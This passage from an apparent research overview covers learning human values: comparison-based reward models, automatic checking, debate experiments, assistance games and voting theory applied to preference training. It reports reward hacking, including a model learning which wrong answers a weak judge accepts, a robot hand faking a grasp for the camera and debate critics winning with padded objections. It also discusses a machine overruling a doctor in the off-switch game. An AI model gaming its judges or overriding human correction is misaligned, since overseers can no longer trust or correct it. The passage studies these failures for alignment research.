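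where δ is the disputed rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how much less an extra pound is worth to people as they get richer. If the return is 5.5 per cent and growth is 2 per cent, δ could be 1.5 with η at 2, or δ could be 0.1 with η at 2.7. Both fit the same savings behaviour. If climate damage stopped growth altogether, the first pair would discount future consumption at 1.5 per cent a year and the second at 0.1 per cent.

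The modeller also decides how to compare losses in rich and poor countries. Some regional models give more weight to people in richer regions, because otherwise the best plan would include very large transfers to poorer ones. Another choice is how much to pay to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. Methods for settling value conflicts among citizens could inform these choices, which can't be derived from the simulation itself.

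It also contains beliefs that may be wrong, such as how much damage each degree of warming does. A powerful optimiser can make such errors worse. If the model leaves out the effect of biofuel crops on food prices, for example, the best simulated policy may devote far too much farmland to those crops.

Records of behaviour are still useful for building the simulation. In the study of Danish car taxes, for example, economists inferred what car owners wanted, not what the Danish government wanted. But if a policy reduces emissions and also lowers citizens' welfare or tax revenue, someone has to decide how much each is worth.

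## Experiments on asking, judging and checking instead of demonstrating

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. A voter who could not design a climate policy, for example, may still be able to say which of two simulated futures she would rather live in. Several training methods rely on this ability instead of on demonstrations.

The methods differ in what they require of people. With comparisons, a person has to pick the better of two results. Automatic checking requires someone to define success in advance, precisely enough for a computer to check. In a debate, a person has to follow an argument about a result she could not assess alone. In an assistance game, the system doesn't know what the person wants and can ask her, so she has to know the answer and be able to convey it.

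### Comparisons

Many separate comparisons can train a reward model, which then gives a score to any answer, including new ones. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual formula from an assumption about the judge. For each answer y to a prompt x, she perceives its true score r(x, y) plus a random disturbance, and she picks the answer with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that she prefers y₁ to y₂ is

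P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry model. It is noisy rationality with only two options, and T-REX used the same formula for ranked recordings of games.

For example, judges might compare two explanations of a diagnosis, A in plain words and B full of abbreviations, and prefer A in 75 comparisons out of 100. A reward model that starts by scoring them equally predicts a 50 per cent preference for A. Fitting raises A's score and lowers B's until the prediction reaches 75 per cent, which happens when the gap between the scores is ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10. The prediction depends only on this gap, so, as Zeng and colleagues note, the scores are unique only once someone fixes the score of one reference answer.

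A language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour π₀. The best policy under that penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives answer A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, and τ is 0.5, the gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of A by 9, so the trained model gives each answer half the time. With τ at 0.25 it multiplies them by 81, and the model gives A 90 per cent of the time. The choice of τ therefore decides how far to trust the reward model.

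In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by having a person compare short video clips of its movements. No person could have demonstrated the backflip by setting the forces at the robot's joints from moment to moment. Instead, the person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained on the model's scores. About 900 choices were enough, and making them took the person less than an hour.

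Comparisons are now a standard part of training language models. In the sequence that Zeng and colleagues describe, a model first imitates answers written by experts, then developers fit a reward model to comparisons, and then the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Sun and van der Schaar explain that mathematics and programming often have rules that can score an answer, but most tasks don't, so developers have to get the reward from data about people. They add that users of products such as ChatGPT continuously supply such data.

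Developers increasingly replace the human judge with a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think this could become the main way of training models on tasks without known answers. However, their experiment shows a problem with it. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its final answer correct. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. As training went on, the rewards kept rising but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept.

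Human judges have the same weakness. In the project that produced the backflip, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the person was judging the camera image, her choices did not distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one.

Adding more judges doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If 60 per cent of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitted model scores the wrong answer about 0.41 higher, and a million more judgements only make that figure more precise. A 75 per cent preference could come from one judge who wavers or from four judges of whom one always dissents. In the second case, the fitted score depends on who did the judging.

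Comparisons are also less reliable when results come late, as with pension reforms. Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RLHS*, propose showing judges a simulation of the consequences before asking which option is better. That should help with a purchase the buyer regrets after a week, but a simulation of a pension reform would depend on most of the assumptions that experts already disagree about.

### Automatic checking

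In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the judge. The system attempts a problem many times, the program scores each attempt 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. The check usually compares the final answer with a stored one for competition mathematics, and runs tests for software. Somebody has to know the answer or write the tests, and code that passes every test can still fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

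A formal proof is a better case, because checking it doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. Like a short delivery route, a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained by searching for proofs that passed Lean's checks. With the help of a second system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

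The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had been unable to say whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, found by an internal system. The company published both a written paper and a version in Lean, which a computer can check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17. No mathematician could have demonstrated this proof, but because a computer could check it, judges didn't have to guess whether it looked right.

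Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check does not directly support the 166-page paper that people are trying to read.

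OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation in which the company posed its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a machine-checked Lean proof, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day. Mint traces the errors to a wrong sign in one paper that also affected two related ones, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 others.

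Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT cited by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He worries about the proofs without a Lean version, and he wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. The number of attempts matters when the check is imperfect. For example, if a model offers proofs for 4,000 problems and 200 are correct, a human referee who accepts every correct proof and misses the error in 5 per cent of the wrong ones would accept 390 proofs. Of those, 190 would be wrong, whereas a sound proof checker would accept only the 200 correct ones.

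A still weaker case followed on 26 October, when OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of modern physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private. The Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be sure the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders therefore have to take the claim on trust, as they would advice from an expert whose reasons they can't examine.

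Even a verified answer may not add much to people's understanding. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. This is a modest problem if people only want to know whether the theorem is true, but a larger one if they have to rely on the proof to decide what to do next.

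Automatic checking therefore works when the best solution is unknown, provided that people can write down the goal exactly and a computer can test whether a result meets it. Most professional goals don't meet these conditions. A program can confirm that a plan for flood defences stays within its budget, but not that the residents will be glad of it in fifty years. The check has to run today, so whoever writes it must replace that distant result with something measurable now, and a strong optimiser will then pursue the substitute. Residents who disagree about whether to protect the old harbour or the new housing will also disagree about what the program should check.

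### Helping the judge

People might use AI assistants to help them judge results that they can't judge alone or check with a program. Leike and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2018, called recursive reward modelling. People first use comparisons to train assistants on tasks that people can judge alone. They then judge harder tasks with the assistants' help, train better assistants on those judgements, and repeat. A councillor who can't assess a flood-defence plan alone might have one assistant check the costs, another summarise the river data and a third look for contradictions.

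The scheme works only if people can split a hard judgement into easier ones and errors stay small as the work passes upwards. If a verdict depends on ten separate reports, each correct 95 per cent of the time, all ten are correct only about 60 per cent of the time. If the assistants all learned from judges with the same blind spot, their reports will agree, which makes the blind spot harder to find.

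Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers, each tries to find flaws in the other's case, and a judge picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

Debate is appealing in theory when the best plan is unknown, because nobody has to rule out every other plan. One system claims that its plan is the best, the other has to produce a better one, and the judge only has to compare the two. If the opponent finds nothing better, the judge has learned that a capable system with an incentive to improve on the plan failed to do so. That is weaker evidence than a proof that the plan is optimal, but stronger than any demonstration provides. The method depends on the judge getting the final comparison right.

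### Do non-experts judge better after a debate?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from earlier studies of debate. In those studies, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

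Carro and colleagues then ran one of the largest human experiments so far, with 507 participants who were not experts on the topics. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each had one true and one false statement. Participants chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. Instead of a debate, others got a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for whichever statement the experimenters had assigned to it. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

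An earlier experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus.

| Study and form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
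| Carro and colleagues, debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, adviser who opposed the judge's first view | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Debate raised accuracy in both experiments, and Rahman and colleagues found almost the same gain for people who doubted the consensus as for people who accepted it. A single adviser either failed to raise accuracy or lowered it. Among people who accepted the consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when the adviser argued against their view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. These results suggest a risk for a doctor or minister who consults one very capable system with no opponent to question it.

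The gains from debate are real but small. Judges in the larger experiment chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and they went from below that level to somewhat above it. They started 10 points below the people who had a single adviser, so part of their gain closed that gap. The final scores of the two groups are about 9 points apart, a difference that could easily be chance because the percentages imply around 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. When Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question on the same topic, accuracy was 58.4 per cent, which they could not distinguish from guessing.

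Combining judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the answers as group votes and found that accuracy was highest when confident people's votes had more weight. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Individual judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the main debate conditions, 61 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could therefore train only on the confident judgements, but in this experiment that would have meant discarding almost three quarters of the data.

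Reading the debates did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The two larger models were far more accurate on their own than people were with a debate, partly because the experimenters had chosen people so that half started out wrong. For questions like these, a developer would get better labels from GPT-5.2 than from the human judges, so the case for using people rests on questions where no model can be trusted to give the labels.

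### Debate as a training signal

A judge who is only slightly better than chance can still be useful in training, as long as the model being trained doesn't learn to exploit her errors. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their mathematics experiment by adding a critic. The same model solved a problem and then, as the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. In each role it was rewarded for persuading the weaker judge.

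With the critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy instead of losing it. Its best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the true answers. The judge itself could solve only 66.7 per cent of the problems, so the model outperformed the weak judge that trained it. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because without true answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

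The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces models that fool the judge by default, and they controlled this with limits of up to 150 words. They concede that these limits can also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a related limitation from earlier work on four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best of the four at a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

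### When the better arguer is wrong

Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people a debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. It padded its case, used technical jargon, argued from a fallacy, or repeated an early impression to reinforce it. The other side's speeches and the facts of the story stayed the same.

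The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. There was too little data to establish an effect for any single trick. Only 30 per cent of judges could identify the side that had used a trick, and they chose that side less often than the other judges did. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and swayed none away, so the 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training would select for effective tricks in much the same way, and for far longer.

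Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The gap may be due to speaking order, or two of the stories may have been easier, since there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout.

A rough calculation shows how little room there is. Let t be the advantage that truth gives a debater, and p the advantage of a trick that only the other side uses. The probability that the judge picks the truth is then

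σ(t − p).

The 57.6 per cent in the experiment by Carro and colleagues corresponds to a t of about 0.31, and a shift of 8.6 points from an even split corresponds to a p of about 0.35. Combining them gives 49 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different questions and people, but it suggests that one ordinary trick could cancel the whole benefit of the debate. If both sides use the trick equally well, its effects cancel and t remains. Debate therefore needs opponents who argue equally well, even when one has the harder case.

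*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive AI systems have become. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position or decided on a donation after a text conversation with an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

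The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly did better than AI. Professional canvassers raised donations to Save the Children by 6.6 pence out of a possible pound, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

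AI was probably more persuasive because it made more claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Listeners could barely detect falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up.

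These conversations about policy had no opponent to answer back, so they are better evidence about a single adviser than about debate. They suggest that it is very risky to let one capable system explain its own work to the person judging it. They also give some support to the word limits that Kenton and colleagues used, since persuasiveness seems to depend largely on how much is said. In a debate, an opponent could point out a false claim, but the judge would still have to decide which of two fluent speakers to believe.

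Debate offers no special way to handle results that arrive late or values that conflict. Two AI systems can argue about what a pension reform will do in thirty years, but neither can show the judge the outcome. If they disagree about whether survival matters more than comfort, there may be no correct answer, and the verdict will depend on who the judge is.

### Asking under uncertainty

A system that trains on comparisons or debates usually ends up with a fixed reward, which it then pursues as if the reward were certainly right. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2016, which researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the machine both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which depends on the situation, on what each of them does, and on θ, which stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability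 for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as the person acts or speaks, so it has a reason to ask. If a question costs c and reveals θ, the machine should ask when

E[max over a of R(a; θ)] − c > max over a of E[R(a; θ)].

The left side is the machine's expected value if it finds out first and then picks the best action, and the right side is its expected value if it acts now.

In the hospital where experts disagreed, a patient gets 8 points from the treatment that suits her priorities (the operation for survival, the drug for comfort), 2 from the other and 6 from the combination. A machine with no information about her priorities can get 6 points by choosing the combination. If asking her takes away 1 point, it gets 8 − 1 = 7 by asking, so it should ask. If it is already 90 per cent sure that she cares mostly about survival, it should operate without asking, because that gets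 7.4 points on average.

The same reasoning can make a machine defer to people. Suppose an operation is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −6, and a doctor knows which. If the machine always operates, its expected score is 2 points. If it lets the doctor stop a harmful operation, its expected score is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a machine that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to let people switch it off.

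Both conclusions depend on how reliable the answers are. If the patient misunderstands the question a quarter of the time, asking her and doing what she says is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 5.5 points, which is less than the 6 available without asking. A machine that assumes she always understands will ask anyway. If the doctor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 1.8 points, and a machine with an accurate estimate of her error rate will overrule her to get 2 points. A machine that overestimates her error rate will overrule her when it shouldn't.

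Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only in very small settings, because the machine has to plan for every θ it considers possible. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) applied them to a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a player build in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures she has in mind. The assistant predicts her next moves and the finished structure, and uses search to plan ahead. In simulation, it did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and in a study with real people it reduced the number of actions players needed.

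This is impressive progress on the planning problem, but the setting suits the method. The player knows exactly which building she wants and sees each block as soon as the assistant places it, so she can correct a mistake at once. A patient choosing between survival and comfort may never have experienced either outcome. She might answer differently after living with the result for a year, when it is too late for her answer to help her. If a whole town has to share one building, θ no longer describes a single person, and the game has no rule for deciding whose wishes count.

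Questions about outcomes are safer than questions about actions when people are likely to be wrong about what their actions lead to. If a machine asks the doctor who underestimates a treatment's success rate whether to treat, her answer will mislead it just as her prescriptions did. If it instead asks how bad the side effects are compared with a successful treatment, she can say 4 out of 10, and her false belief about the success rate won't distort her answer.

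But her answer is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it as it does to her prescriptions. A patient who says she doesn't want the operation may care more about comfort than survival, or she may be afraid of the anaesthetic, want to spare her family the cost, or be repeating what the last doctor told her. A follow-up question could help a machine tell some of these cases apart, but only if the machine already has a roughly correct account of why people say what they say.

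## Studies of combining and negotiating conflicting values

Even a machine that has learned exactly what each person wants needs a rule for combining their wishes when it must make one decision for all of them. The hospital whose doctors disagreed about survival and comfort faced this problem.

Reasonable rules for combining people's preferences can give different answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare an option worth 2 points to everyone with an option worth 3 points to half of the people and 1 point to the rest. Adding the points makes the two options equal. Multiplying them favours the option that treats everyone alike, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. We can't settle whether to add or multiply by learning more about what people want.

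### When majorities contradict each other

Rankings are easier to collect than points, and majority voting is the obvious way to combine them. Suppose three councillors have to choose a flood defence.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sea wall | Marsh | Relocation |
| Ben | Marsh | Relocation | Sea wall |
| Cara | Relocation | Sea wall | Marsh |

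Councillors Ana and Cara prefer a sea wall to restoring the marsh, Ana and Ben prefer restoring the marsh to relocating the houses, and Ben and Cara prefer relocating the houses to the wall. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each councillor's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

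Training a reward model on the councillors' comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. If the data contain every pair equally often, all three options get the same score. But *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons are in the data. If wall against marsh appears four times as often as each of the other pairs, the wall gets a score of about 0.23, relocation 0 and the marsh −0.23. If marsh against relocation appears most often, the marsh gets the highest score.

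In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some defect of this general kind. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings the voters might have.
- It produces a group ranking of all the options, which may contain ties but no cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
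- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

The proof is short for rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. With three voters, such a rule must treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the option with two votes wins, the councillors' rankings produce a cycle, and if it loses, they produce the same cycle in reverse. The only other possibility is a tie, which also fails. Suppose Ana and Cara both rank the options wall, marsh, relocation, while Ben ranks them marsh, relocation, wall. The wall ties with both the marsh and relocation, so the marsh must tie with relocation, even though all three councillors prefer the marsh. Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that give some voters more say than others.

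We can still make group decisions, but we have to give up one of the conditions. Sometimes this does little harm. If the councillors cared only about cost, and each liked an option less the further it was from their ideal budget, majority voting would not produce a cycle. A rule could also use how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but it would then need a common scale for comparing different people's feelings.

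### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who fit one reward model to many people's comparisons are already using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's judgements, which they call hidden context. The missing fact may be who made each comparison. They proved that the usual method then ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule from the eighteenth century:

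BC(a) = average over all options b of p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b in which people choose a. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs equally common, and a separate score for each option. The method then adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual one (leaving aside a small penalty for large scores), so options that win more often get higher scores.

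Scoring each option by how many others it beats in each person's ranking can produce a winner even when most people prefer a different option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to either alternative.

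The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model therefore predicts that people choose red over blue 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent prefer blue. A language model that starts by giving each colour equally often and trains on these scores with a weak penalty (a τ of 0.1 in the formula from the previous section) learns to answer red about 95 per cent of the time.

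Nobody ranks green first, but without it blue would beat red by three votes to two. Borda counting therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. The same thing would happen if green were a slightly worse shade of red, so adding a near-copy of red is enough to make red win. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a real risk for language models, because the models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone then has to decide which answers count as similar.

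Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who prefer blue falsely rank red last, the count becomes blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and they get blue. One response is to use a median of fitted models, because exaggeration usually moves a median less than an average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes this approach to Kleine Buening and colleagues.

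Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then rank options by how many of these votes they win, so blue would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that ordinary training also follows majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison, though one person's label is weak evidence of what most people think.

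Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use the scores and instead trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when majority preferences don't form a cycle, this method finds the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, which ordinary training can miss. When the councillors' preferences form a cycle, it chooses each option a third of the time. That may be fine for a chatbot, which can answer each user differently, but a town that has built a sea wall can't easily replace it with a marsh.

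Borda counting has the advantage of favouring options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. A reward model may not do this reliably. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of its features can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons.

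### Strong feelings and hidden disagreement

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less.

Suppose 80 per cent of the students are rich and lose 1 point each by reading about the grant, while the poorer students gain 20 each. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted score for mentioning it is 1.39 lower. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained only a tenth of a point each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when some context is hidden, no method can always recover the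 ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Their remedy is to detect the disagreement. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each range has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted share of people who choose a over b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A wide range suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. Developers can look into such answers, or score each answer near the bottom of its range as a precaution.

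They tested this on human comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models' training data didn't include which criterion the raters had used. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's choice of the more helpful of two answers to ordinary prompts.

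| Scoring method | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, bottom 1 per cent | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule, under which one bad score can be enough to reject an answer. Modelling the range did not help by itself. Caution is sensible when an answer might help someone commit a crime, but it may not help with the Pell Grant, because the comparisons still wouldn't show how much the poorer students gain. The experiment also used two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people with opposing values.

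### Learning a separate model for each person

A system can avoid pooling comparisons if it records who made each one. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each "teacher", a person or program that compares pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour. It then trains several policies that weight the teachers differently, and lets each teacher choose the policy that suits them best.

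In the main experiments, the teachers were programs. For a simulated running robot, one teacher put more weight on speed and the other on saving energy. At the standard level of conflict, each gave 60 per cent of the weight to its main goal and 40 per cent to the other. Adikari and colleagues also tested splits of 75–25 and 90–10. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is what the same algorithm achieves when given the teachers' true rewards. LEMUR scored above 0.9 for both teachers at every level. With a hopping robot, it reached 81 to 87 per cent of the comparison algorithm's reward at the standard level and 86 to 97 per cent at a higher one. A single reward model trained on both teachers' answers made almost no progress.

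LEMUR handles rising conflict partly because the teachers do not have to share a policy. Each teacher's score comes from the best of six policies for that teacher, which somewhat favours LEMUR in comparisons with methods that produce only one policy. The main version also uses each teacher's true weights for speed and energy, although a version without them still learned to serve both teachers.

Adikari and colleagues measured how well one shared policy could do, using a score that gives two thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. LEMUR's best shared policy scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for an earlier method that learns from pooled answers. But they used the true rewards to pick that policy, and they chose the two-thirds weight themselves. They say that LEMUR does not choose a single compromise and that deciding what is fair is a separate question.

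The only human teachers were the researchers, who made 200 comparisons for each of two roles. The written instructions for one role were to prefer fast running, and for the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. This shows that the method can run on human answers, but the conflicting preferences were assigned and nobody had anything at stake.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to preserve disagreement when the data don't record who gave each judgement. The method fits a small set of weighted reward models that together reproduce the observed split in preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, models with 60 per cent of the total weight score that answer higher. A system can then show users several answers or vary its answers in these proportions.

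### Letting feedback set the weights

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, describe a study in which patients and doctors weighed six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Doctors ranked method and frequency last. Averaging the two groups' answers would hide this difference.

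PiPrO uses one adjustable weight, α, to combine a score based on the community's view of a case with a score based on the doctors' view:

combined score = α · community score + (1 − α) · doctors' score.

The system adjusts α so that its predictions agree more often with feedback from both groups. Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated cases, with no real patients or doctors. The task was to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would take their medicine. A language model produced the two views of each case. Random errors represented disagreement within the community, and the simulated doctors gave feedback on only some cases and were sometimes too optimistic.

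α moved towards the doctors when the community's feedback became less accurate, and towards the community when the doctors became more biased. This is a reasonable way to handle unreliable advice, but the simulation doesn't test how to settle a conflict of values, because every case had a correct answer. A patient who cares more than her doctor about taking fewer pills isn't making a mistake, and no outcome could show whose priorities deserve more weight.

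The learned weights weren't always best for prediction either. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but training often pushed it close to 0 or 1. In one example where neither group's feedback had added errors, α rose almost to 1, which left the doctors' feedback with very little weight. Rewarding a system for agreement can therefore give one side almost all the influence even when the other side is just as reliable.

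### Asking the public

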